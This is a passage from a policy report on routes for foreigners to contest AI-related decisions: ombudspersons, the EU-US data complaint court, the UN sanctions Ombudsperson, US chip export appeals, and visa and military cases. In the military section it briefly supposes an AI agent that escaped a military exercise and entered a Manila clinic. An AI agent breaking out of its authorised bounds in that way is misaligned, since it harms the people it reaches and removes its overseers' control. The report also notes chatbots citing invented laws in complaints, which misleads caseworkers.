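The clinic's case shows what such an office would need. It would have to accept complaints from people who had never used the developer's products, and it would need the developer's test records, which only the developer's home state can easily force the company to hand over. It would also need the support of a body with power over those it investigates. The European Ombudsman can turn to a parliament that elects and can dismiss the Commission's leadership. A UN ombudsperson could report to the General Assembly, but the Assembly has no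 comparable power over a company in San Francisco or over the US government.

States could fill some of these gaps by treaty. Those with frontier developers could promise to give the ombudsperson access to records and to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. The United States and China would have little reason to sign, but a group of other countries could start without them and make cooperation with the ombudsperson a condition of selling AI services in their markets. That would give the office some leverage over companies, but none over a dominant state's own decisions, such as the refusal of the Malaysian operator's chip licence.

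### The flood of AI-written complaints

The most serious practical objection to any new ombudsperson is the number of complaints it would receive. People now use chatbots to find out where to complain and to write the complaint, often with poor results. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and attributes part of the rise to AI. It found that 2,249 of them were outside its mandate, for instance because they had nothing to do with EU institutions. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, and in many of them the complainant had never contacted the institution concerned, which often was not responsible for the matter.

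Complaints within the mandate rose by 42%, according to an activity report from the European Ombudsman. The figures imply that about three in ten of the additional complaints concerned something the office could in principle examine. It opened 492 inquiries, an increase of 19%. That is one for every seven complaints, compared with one for every five or six in 2024, so the office now has to sort through more complaints for each inquiry it opens. It has 75 permanent posts.

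Other bodies report similar trouble:

- The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, almost five times as many as in 2024. Many concerned companies and national authorities, which he does not supervise, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*.
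- At the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, AI appeared to have written or heavily shaped up to a third of the replies to initial assessments in a small sample. In extreme cases, paid representatives answered a six-page decision with more than 200 pages, writes Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*.
- The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23%, and told the authors of Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* that some AI-written ones contained irrelevant or inaccurate material.
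- Belgium's Pensions Ombudsman hears from people who doubt a correct-looking official answer because a chatbot gave them a different one, according to European Pensions' *'New development' as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*.

AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman also reports record demand, but its *Annual report 2025 to 2026* attributes this to people feeling let down by health and government services and does not mention AI.

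An AI ombudsperson would probably receive more complaints than any of these offices. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in half a year, about 15 times the European Ombudsman's caseload for all of 2025. If even a small share of those users took their complaints further, they could easily crowd out the clinic.

Better sorting at the start helps reduce complaints outside an ombudsperson's mandate. Since October 2025 the European Ombudsman has answered emailed complaints with a standard message directing people to an online form that guides them through the necessary details. The share of complaints outside the mandate fell from about 67% to 47% in the last two months of the year. Some of that fall occurred only because the office no longer records the emails as complaints. Nobody knows how many people with a good case gave up when they received the message, so an AI ombudsperson should check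 a sample of the people it turns away.

Grouping complaints would help more. It suits AI particularly well because one system tends to make the same mistake with many people. If 3,000 rejected applicants complain about one screening tool, the office can investigate the tool once. Both the Berkeley paper and Masaar propose letting groups seek redress together and letting consumer or civil-society organisations act for them. But a group inquiry can only establish that the tool treats employment gaps unfairly. Someone still has to review the Nairobi applicant's own file to decide whether she should have had an interview.

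Ombudsman offices can also use AI themselves. The European Ombudsman is testing a system that summarises long attachments and polishes drafts, but does not let it decide which complaints are admissible or which to handle first. This limit is sensible, though staff must still do most of the sorting.

The flood of complaints also includes some from people who could not have complained before. Harris reports that AI helps some vulnerable people explain complicated experiences and can overcome language and literacy barriers. The benefit is probably greatest for foreigners. The applicant can write to a German authority in good German without paying a translator, and the clinic can turn its logs into a clear account for an official in Brussels. Both should supply the facts and dates themselves, keep the text short, and check every law or ruling the chatbot cites, because caseworkers lose time on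 invented ones.

An overloaded office should have more freedom to choose its cases. But complaints from abroad are the easiest to drop, because the people who send them have no member of parliament who can question the decision. A law that creates an AI ombudsperson should let the office reject complaints that are trivial, repetitive or better suited to another body, but forbid it to reject any complaint because of where the complainant lives.

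## How foreigners obtained review of security decisions

States are least willing to hear complaints from foreigners when security is at stake. Yet the United States lets many Europeans complain about its intelligence agencies, and the UN Security Council lets people on its main terrorism sanctions list apply to an ombudsperson for removal. In both cases, a European court had first ruled that the existing arrangements violated basic rights, though the rulings concerned spying and frozen bank accounts rather than AI.

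### The Privacy Shield Ombudsperson

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that US agencies were collecting huge amounts of data from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, which he said did not protect it. Under EU law, companies can send personal data abroad without extra safeguards only if the European Commission has found that the receiving country protects it about as well as the EU does. In October 2015 the EU Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the Commission decision that had allowed such transfers to the United States.

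Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 and created an Ombudsperson, a senior State Department official, to handle complaints about surveillance. Europeans sent complaints through a national authority and did not have to prove that US agencies had spied on them. The Ombudsperson would reply that the complaint had been investigated and that the agencies had either obeyed US law or corrected any breach, without saying which.

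Schrems challenged the transfers again, and on 16 July 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield in *Schrems II* (C-311/18). It found that US surveillance went further than was strictly necessary and that the Ombudsperson was not an adequate substitute for a court. The Ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State and had no special protection from dismissal, and nothing suggested that the office could issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

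### A complaint to the Data Protection Review Court

President Biden responded with Executive Order 14086 in October 2022, and the attorney general set up the Data Protection Review Court under it. The court is part of the executive branch rather than the judiciary. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government for four-year terms and may dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct, neglect of duty or incapacity. Their decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

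Suppose a Kenyan student in Munich believes that a US agency has read the messages in her American email account. Her complaint would go through these steps:

1. She files it with her data protection authority, in German if she likes. She explains how her data reached the United States, what she thinks happened and what she wants. The data must have left the EU after 10 July 2023, but she need not show that an agency collected it.
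2. The authority checks her identity and whether the complaint is complete. The secretariat of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national authorities together, sends it on to Washington.
3. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, investigates. If the officer finds a breach, the agency must remedy it, for example by deleting her messages.
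4. She receives a standard reply through her own authority.
5. Within 60 days, she can ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the outcome.
6. Three judges examine the file. A special advocate with access to secret material argues for her interests but is not her lawyer and cannot tell her what the file contains.
7. She receives another standard reply, which is almost identical to the first.

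The replies neither confirm nor deny that anyone spied on her. They state that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or resulted in an order for "appropriate remediation". The student would get the same reply if no agency had seen her messages, if one had read them lawfully, or if one had read them illegally and then deleted them. This secrecy is justified because a foreign spy could otherwise file a complaint to find out whether the Americans were watching. But she has to decide whether to ask for a review without knowing what the officer found. The Commerce Department must check at least every five years whether material about her complaint is still secret, and she may learn more then.

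The officer had apparently received no complaints by the European Commission's first review in 2024. The court doesn't appear to have published how many cases it has decided since then, so the evidence that it works comes from its rules rather than its results.

Most foreigners can't use the procedure. It covers only data sent from countries the attorney general has designated, which are the EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. If the same student had stayed in Nairobi and her messages had gone directly from Kenya to a US server, nobody would have to consider her complaint.

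### The Latombe case and the appeal

The Commission approved the new arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that US agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation.

The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It cited the limits on removing the judges and the rule that neither the attorney general nor the agencies may improperly influence them. It also held that EU law did not require a judge to approve bulk collection in advance, provided that a court could review it afterwards.

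The case also had a procedural weakness. Latombe went directly to the EU courts instead of a national one, so he also had to show that the approval affected him directly (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The General Court rejected his arguments without deciding whether it did. Joe Jones, quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects the Court of Justice to consider the substance as well, because it sees itself as a guardian of the right to data protection.

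Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States among the parties, so a dominant state has to defend its complaints procedure before foreign judges. The appeal was still undecided on 19 November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

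### What the removal of board members changed

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent five-seat agency. This left the board without a quorum and disrupted its annual review of the complaints procedure, according to *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026).

The board doesn't decide complaints, so the student in Munich can still file one. But its review matters more than it would in an ordinary court system, because neither she nor the press will ever learn what the judges read or decided. The board was supposed to look at the secret files and report whether the officer and the court had examined complaints properly and whether the agencies had obeyed. Without that review, Europeans have to rely on assurances from the government they are complaining about.

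The General Court did not take the removals into account because it judged the Commission's approval on the facts of July 2023. Schrems may be able to raise them in a new challenge. The Court of Justice held in his first case, which he won, that judges examining such an approval must also consider later events. He was drafting the new challenge in August 2026 but had not filed it by late November.

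He also plans to rely on *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC member without cause. The European Data Protection Board asked the Commission in July to review the framework because of that ruling. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official in charge, answered that the ruling chiefly concerned the framework's commercial side, where the FTC enforces companies' privacy promises, and not government access to data. She is right about the FTC's role, but European judges may be more sceptical of the US promise to protect the Data Protection Review Court's judges from dismissal, since the protection for FTC members did not hold.

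### The Kadi judgment

The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and organisations it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State. Every UN member must freeze their assets and refuse them entry. A committee of the Council's 15 members decides who is on the list. In the list's early years, people on it were given no hearing and often were not told why they had been listed, and a single committee member could block their removal.

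A UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001. The EU then froze his assets under a regulation that copied the list, and he sued. In September 2008 the Court of Justice ruled in *Kadi* (C-402/05 P) that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out a Security Council decision. Kadi had not been able to see or answer the evidence against him, so the Court annulled the regulation as far as it applied to him. The Court could not take him off the UN list, and it left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could fix the procedure.

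The Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. In September 2010 the General Court annulled that decision too. The UN removed him from its sanctions list in October 2012, after an ombudsperson reviewed his case.

### How the UN Ombudsperson works

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson by [resolution 1904](2009) in December 2009, 15 months after the first judgment.

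At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and set out the arguments, and the committee still had to agree unanimously before it removed anyone.

The Council reversed this in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions now end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the case. They continue only if all 15 members agree to keep them, or if a member sends the matter to the Security Council itself, where a permanent member could veto the removal. Committee members apparently used neither option in the first decade. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays.

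The case of Yassine Chekkouri, in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), gives an idea of the timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2023 | The office sends his petition to the committee |
| 23 December 2023 | It finishes gathering information from governments |
| 23 April 2024 | After a period of dialogue, the Ombudsperson submits a report |
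| 21 June 2024 | The Ombudsperson presents the report to the committee |
| 23 August 2024 | The committee removes Chekkouri from the list |
| 6 September 2024 | He receives formal notice and a redacted copy of the report |

Chekkouri came off the list 63 days after the presentation. In the next successful case, Lionel Dumont's, the gap was exactly 60 days. The committee refused three requests in the same period, each on the day of the presentation. This fits the 2011 rule, because members who dislike a removal can let the deadline pass without having to vote for it.

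The Ombudsperson asks whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today. Governments that want to keep someone on the list are expected to answer the petitioner's account, and the Ombudsperson does not have to accept the findings of a national court. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified information. Some governments still do not reply to the office, including seven states in two cases that ended in mid-2024.

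A successful petitioner gets more than the student in Munich would, because he can travel and use his bank account again. Since June 2024, petitioners have also received a redacted copy of the whole report, whether they win or lose. But even those who win get no compensation and no ruling that the original decision to list them was wrong, because the Ombudsperson does not review that decision.

### The record of petitions

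The office had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). Of the 105 completed cases, 72 succeeded and 33 failed. The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) reports that the committee removed one more name in June 2025 after a petition.

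Petitioners have become less successful. They won 57 of 74 cases (77%) up to February 2019, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2019), but only 15 of 31 (48%) from then until March 2025. The most likely reason is that people with the weakest evidence against them petitioned first. Governments may also defend listings better now, or pressure from courts may have eased. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right from the published figures, because the reports on individual cases are confidential.

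Few people apply. The office accepted no new petitions between late March and late September 2024, and only one in the following six months. Richard Malanjum, the Malaysian judge who was Ombudsperson at the time, thought many people on the list, especially in South-East Asia, did not know about the procedure.

Support from a powerful government can get a name off the sanctions list faster than the Ombudsperson can. In February 2026 the Security Council removed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that had led the overthrow of Syria's government, because the United States wanted the new authorities to be able to govern and attract money for reconstruction. China objected at first, and an analyst told Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list*, that China saw a chance to gain influence over Syria's counterterrorism policy. The Ombudsperson is therefore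 most useful to people no government wants to sponsor.

### Did the powerful side give way because of European courts?

The obvious explanation for both procedures is leverage. The United States wanted European data to keep flowing to its companies, and the Security Council wanted European states to enforce its sanctions. A European court could make either unlawful. The dates fit this explanation well:

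| European ruling | Concession | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015: Safe Harbor is invalid | July 2016: an Ombudsperson in the State Department | 9 months |
| July 2020: Privacy Shield is invalid | October 2022: judges with some protection from dismissal and binding powers | 27 months |
| September 2008: the EU's freeze of Kadi's assets is unlawful | December 2009: a UN Ombudsperson who cannot recommend removal | 15 months |
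| September 2010: the renewed freeze is unlawful | June 2011: recommendations to remove a name take effect by default | 9 months |

The content of the concessions is stronger evidence than their timing, because governments were discussing reforms throughout these years. The Court of Justice criticised the Privacy Shield Ombudsperson for lacking independence and binding powers, and the executive order supplied a version of both. Under the order, the attorney general may designate a country only if designation serves US national interests, the country has safeguards for Americans' data in its own surveillance, and it allows, or is expected to allow, commercial transfers of personal data to the United States. A government that simply wanted to treat foreigners fairly would have had no reason to make commercial data transfers a condition.

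The White House presented the order as a way to restore the legal basis for data flows that it called critical to a $7.1 trillion economic relationship. In resolution 1904, the UN Security Council acknowledged "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to states' enforcement of the sanctions.

The courts' independence from European governments also mattered. The Commission had approved Privacy Shield with its weak Ombudsperson and defended it in court. In *Kadi*, the EU institutions, France and the United Kingdom all argued against the businessman. If the matter had been left to these governments, the Americans could probably have settled it with written assurances. France and the United Kingdom were permanent members of the Security Council and, at the time, both bound by the Court of Justice, so they had good reason to want a procedure that spared them from choosing between their duties to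 the UN and to the EU.

But Europe withheld little cooperation in practice. Kadi's assets stayed frozen until the UN removed him from its list. After *Schrems II*, most companies kept sending data under standard contracts, which the Court had left valid in principle. Those transfers were still at risk. In May 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States, though the new framework was in place before the order took effect. In both cases the threat of losing cooperation seems to have been enough to secure review.

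### Other explanations

Persuasion may have helped foreigners obtain review. The Snowden revelations embarrassed the US government in front of its allies, and in January 2014, before any European court had ruled on the data transfers, President Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to give foreigners' data some of the protections that Americans enjoyed. But his directive gave foreigners no way to complain, and the United States created a complaint channel only when it needed to replace Safe Harbor.

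The UN also began its reforms before *Kadi*. World leaders called for fair and clear procedures for sanctions lists in 2005, and a year later the Security Council set up a Focal Point, an office that forwarded requests for removal to governments. According to the Charity & Security Network, a group of states led by Austria and Switzerland pressed for a stronger Ombudsperson and for listed people to see the evidence against them. The Council could have kept the Focal Point if there had been no judgments, but its response to them might have been much weaker if these states had not already worked out proposals.

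The UN's other sanctions lists are a harder test for the leverage explanation. They still have only the Focal Point, which the Council decided to reform in July 2024, as the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting* explains. European courts have ruled on these lists too. In *Al-Dulimi* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the rights of an Iraqi man and his company by carrying out UN sanctions without a proper court review, but the Council didn't respond by extending the Ombudsperson's mandate to the Iraq list. One adverse ruling is evidently not enough to bring about that change. The Al-Qaida list had attracted many more lawsuits, in several countries, and Council members could agree that they wanted its sanctions to last.

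The US agencies and the Security Council probably agreed to review partly because they gave up little. The US review was secret and produced no public finding against the agencies, and the Security Council kept the power to overrule its Ombudsperson. Leverage best explains why both agreed to a review with real effects, while the work of diplomats and campaigners helps explain the form it took. Neither case gives much reason to think that a European court could have forced a major concession.

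### How the concessions can shrink

A US president can revoke the executive order unilaterally, and the attorney general can rewrite the court's rules. If the order were revoked, the Commission would have to reconsider its approval, on which more than 3,700 organisations relied in November 2026. Satish points out that those organisations could then face claims for damages. In January 2025 the General Court for the first time ordered the Commission itself to compensate a person for an unlawful transfer of his data.

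Weakening the system gradually is easier than abolishing it. When the oversight board's members were removed, the order, the officer and the court stayed in place, and the Commission did not suspend the framework. European officials have reason to be patient, since suspending it would also hurt European companies. The leverage that produced the Data Protection Review Court therefore does little to prevent its neglect, though it protects the court well against abolition. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

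The UN already neglects its Ombudsperson's office. In 2023 Malanjum warned that his contract and the structure of the office did not fully guarantee its independence, although nobody had tried to influence him (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2023). He worked as a consultant whose contract depended on the budget. During the UN's cash shortage, he had to postpone an interview with a petitioner because there was no money for the trip, and translations of his reports took longer. In March 2025 he resigned with effect from 1 October, more than a year before his term ended. Prospective petitioners would need to check who holds the office before they plan a petition.

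In 2026 a dispute over Iran kept the Security Council from agreeing on chairs for its sanctions committees, including this one, and the countries holding the Council's monthly presidency did only the most urgent work. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) mentions requests for new listings and exemptions among the tasks they generally kept up, but not requests for removal. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reports that the deadlock was still unresolved in August. The deadlock does not necessarily stop all petitions, since the committee also had no chair in early 2025 and still removed Dumont from the list and refused another petitioner. But the 60 days begin only once the committee has considered a case, so if it rarely meets, petitioners can be left waiting even though it has never voted against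 them.

The Ombudsperson's mandate also expires on 17 June 2027, as the UN Secretary-General's *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) confirms. The US procedure continues until somebody abolishes it, but the UN office will close on that date unless the Security Council votes to renew the mandate, which any permanent member can veto.

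## Contesting a dominant state's own AI decisions

The United States agreed to hear foreigners' complaints about surveillance, and the Security Council about sanctions, largely because European courts had threatened something each wanted. No court has created similar pressure over AI decisions, so foreigners have to use whatever ordinary procedures are open to them. The most developed of these procedures concern chip exports.

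### The Malaysian operator's licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced American chips. Its rule of 19 November 2026 contains two licence requirements that matter to the operator, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. One covers advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The other covers chips for a data centre in any country that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. That limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

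The operator therefore needs a licence even if it drops its Chinese customer, while a nearby American-owned data centre could install the same chips without one. BIS considers each application individually but also weighs how well Malaysia enforces export controls, so it could refuse an operator with a clean record because US officials distrust the operator's government.

Chip sellers usually apply for licences to export from the United States, so the operator may need its supplier's help. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises companies to work out early who should apply. BIS normally warns an applicant before refusing and allows 20 days for a reply. After a refusal, the appeals procedure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* is open to "any person directly and adversely affected", whatever their nationality. The operator can argue that this includes the intended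 buyer. The appeal works like this:

1. A written appeal must reach the Under Secretary who heads BIS within 45 days of the date on the refusal.
2. It must explain how the refusal harms the operator and why BIS should change it. The operator can also request an informal hearing, normally in Washington, but the Under Secretary may say no.
3. The Under Secretary decides within "a reasonable time" and gives written reasons. The decision is final.

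The refusal stays in force in the meantime unless the Under Secretary suspends it. Since the agency is reviewing its own decision, the operator will probably do better by offering better terms than by complaining about unfairness. It could promise to keep its Chinese customer below the threshold, share its identity checks on customers and accept inspections.

An operator that describes its past business in an appeal might also give BIS evidence for a penalty. BIS now maintains that older rules already covered some data centres whose chips mainly served a Chinese company remotely, and it advises anyone who broke those rules to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An operator should therefore see an export lawyer before appealing.

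Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with that much computing power have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some may not know they need one. Operators that only rent out space and power often cannot see who ultimately uses the machines, as the analyst Royce Tan points out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

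Nobody can appeal against the rule itself, but BIS accepts comments on it until 19 January 2027 and accepts requests to change it at any time. The operator could ask BIS to extend American companies' exemption to Malaysian companies with good records. It should leave out its customers' names, because agencies normally publish comments.

### Removal from the Entity List

The operator would be worse off on the Entity List. Anyone supplying specified American items to the foreign companies, people and addresses on that list needs a licence. The United States has blacklisted several companies in South-East Asia over suspected chip smuggling, including three it described as Malaysian. Malaysia says only two of the three are Malaysian, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

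A listed company can write to a committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Under the procedures in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. On the UN's Al-Qaida list, removal is the default once the ombudsperson recommends it. An American agency that loses a committee vote can take the matter to higher committees and finally to the president. The company cannot do this, nor can it use the licence appeals procedure.

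Some requests succeed. In one case, the committee approved a person's request and the Bureau of Industry and Security removed them from the list. The bureau announced further removals in November 2025 after reviewing additional information (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A company has the best chance if it can show that officials confused it with another firm or that it has ended the business they objected to. Moloney (2025) wants to protect the bureau's authority over the list but criticises its lack of transparency, long delays and limited court review.

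### What American courts will review

Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies in court. Judges can still intervene if an agency plainly exceeds its powers, but such challenges rarely succeed, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji, a Chinese spinning company, was on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. It argued that Congress had not included human rights among the grounds for listing. The court answered that the company had to show a breach of a "clear and mandatory" limit.

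A challenger to the November rule would have stronger arguments than Changji had. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and that it supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The operator could argue that Congress never granted those powers. But BIS did not breach a clear prohibition by changing its mind, and American judges tend to defer to the government on security.

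Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for self-driving cars, had more success with a claim under the US Constitution. The Pentagon had put it on a separate list of Chinese military companies. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the government should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon gives it that chance, more than two and a half years after the Pentagon first listed it.

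The *Hesai* case would probably not help the operator. The Pentagon had publicly labelled Hesai and excluded it from government contracts, whereas BIS keeps licence refusals confidential. Foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States also generally have no constitutional right to a fair procedure there.

China offers about as little recourse. Under its Export Control Law of 2020, anyone refused a licence can request administrative reconsideration, but the resulting decision is final and cannot be challenged in court. Foreign buyers on China's control list can ask to be removed once they have corrected the conduct that put them there.

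### Access to restricted models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign users.

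A hospital in Manila that had relied on one of these models could have tried the BIS appeals procedure, because the order came from the same department. But the 45 days to appeal run from the date on a written notice, which Anthropic received and its customers did not. An appeal could also hardly have produced a decision in time. Two weeks after the order, the government restored access for some "trusted" American companies (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the government was ending the controls.

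Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that the law should set a transparent and fair process for doing so. Such a process could include users, for example by giving foreign hospitals time to switch to another model before they lose access, unless the danger is immediate.

Even the UK, a close American ally, had to rely on diplomacy. In September 2026 its AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, stood to lose early access to new American models, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October the Trump administration withdrew its request that developers hold the models back. British lobbying may have contributed, but so may a general softening of American policy.

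China's leading developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. A foreigner who already has a copy can keep using it even if the Chinese government changes its policy, which may be more useful than a right of appeal.

### Military use of AI

If US forces bomb a house because software wrongly matched it to a target, survivors can report the deaths to the responsible US command, which may investigate. Pentagon rules from 2023 call for ways to receive such reports from the public, but in 2025 the department moved to close the centre meant to improve this work. Survivors may therefore need to check whether anyone still answers reports, and may need a journalist or human rights group to press their case. Reporters' investigations helped lead the Pentagon to admit that a 2021 drone strike in Kabul had killed ten civilians, and to promise payments.

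These payments are voluntary. Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them in 2019, and the Pentagon made none in 2020. American courts offer even less help. After US missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, its owners sued. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their claim in *El-Shifa* (2010) because judges do not review a president's choice of military targets.

The Foreign Claims Act is more useful, although it excludes damage from combat. It lets people and organisations abroad file claims, normally within two years, for damage caused by the activities of US forces. If the agent that entered the Manila clinic had belonged to the US military and escaped from an exercise, the clinic could file such a claim. However, the procedure does not require the military to disclose whether AI played a part.

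China has no publicly known comparable procedure for foreigners. Its Administrative Litigation Law also bars lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

### AI-assisted visa decisions

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for Hamas, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". An applicant abroad who is refused a visa can usually reapply with better evidence, but cannot appeal to an independent body. American courts almost never review a consul's refusal. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court held that even a US citizen had no constitutional right that would let her challenge her husband's visa refusal.

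Foreigners already in the country can contest such decisions much more successfully. In spring 2025 the US government ran about 1.3 million foreign students' names through a criminal records database and cancelled thousands of students' records after matches, some of which concerned dismissed charges or minor offences. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, many judges ruled for them, and within weeks the government restored the records. The matching was simple by the standards of frontier AI, but students could bring the same lawsuits if a language model had done it.

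Travelers who are repeatedly stopped by border officers can also use the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which is open to foreigners. The program can correct a mistaken identity, but it usually does not tell applicants whether they are on a watchlist.

The British Home Office used to sort visa applications with software that counted some nationalities as a risk. It dropped the tool in 2020 after a migrants' rights group and the campaign organisation Foxglove went to court, so no applicant had to sue. A foreigner who suspects that a country's visa software discriminates can look for an organisation there that can bring such a case.

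China's immigration law lets officials refuse a visa without giving reasons. Foreigners in China cannot appeal a refusal to extend an ordinary visa, because the law makes that decision final.

### The pace of development

No complaint or appeal channel exists for a person who objects to how fast the United States or China is developing AI, because there is no single decision to appeal and no agency in either country sets the pace. A foreigner can comment on draft rules in both countries or ask her own government to raise the matter. She can also write to a member of Congress, who has no electoral reason to respond because she cannot vote. These are forms of political persuasion, and none of the recipients is obliged to answer her.

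### Petitions to the UN and the Inter-American Commission

The UN Human Rights Committee can consider complaints from individuals only against states that have joined the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Neither the United States nor China has joined the Protocol, so the committee cannot consider complaints against either country. The United States has ratified the Covenant itself, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

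The UN's special rapporteurs, independent experts on subjects such as privacy and freedom of expression, can write to any government about an alleged violation. The complainant does not need a lawyer and does not have to go to court first. The experts normally publish their letter and any reply after 60 days. Governments can ignore the letter, but once published it may attract press attention or help a domestic organisation that is preparing a lawsuit.

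The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts petitions against the United States, a member of the Organization of American States, but not against China. Petitioners can be from anywhere, but they must usually have tried the American courts first and must file within six months of the final decision. The Commission can find that the United States violated the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man and recommend compensation. It cannot enforce its decisions, and the United States does not regard the declaration as binding. The stronger Inter-American Court has no jurisdiction because the United States has not ratified the treaty that gives the court its powers.

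This can be slow. Panamanians who had lost relatives or homes in the 1989 US invasion filed a petition in 1990. In 2018 the Commission found the United States responsible and recommended reparations. Still, it is encouraging that the Commission was willing to judge what US forces had done abroad.

A survivor of an AI-assisted strike would have the best claim of this kind. The Malaysian operator would have almost no claim, because the Commission protects people rather than companies, and access to Nvidia chips is not a human right.

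### How the United States responds to pressure

Any new design for leverage has to survive retaliation. American responses to foreign digital rules have been frequent and increasingly personal:

| Date | What a foreign government did | How the United States responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Canada was about to collect a tax on digital services | President Trump broke off trade talks |
| August 2025 | Several countries kept digital taxes and rules | He threatened them with tariffs and limits on chip exports |
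| December 2025 | The EU fined the platform X €120 million | The US trade office threatened European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral |
| December 2025 | The EU continued to enforce its platform rules | The State Department imposed visa bans on a former EU commissioner and four campaigners |
| 2026 | The EU fined Google €890 million | President Trump warned of serious consequences |

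Canada dropped its digital services tax within two days of a US threat, but the EU did not withdraw its fine on X. Threats have therefore worked better against the country that sells most of its exports to the United States. The August 2025 threat to restrict chip exports is the most relevant, because a country that demanded a hearing about chips could lose access to them.

China retaliates too. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, European carmakers began running short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

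### Making market access depend on complaint rights

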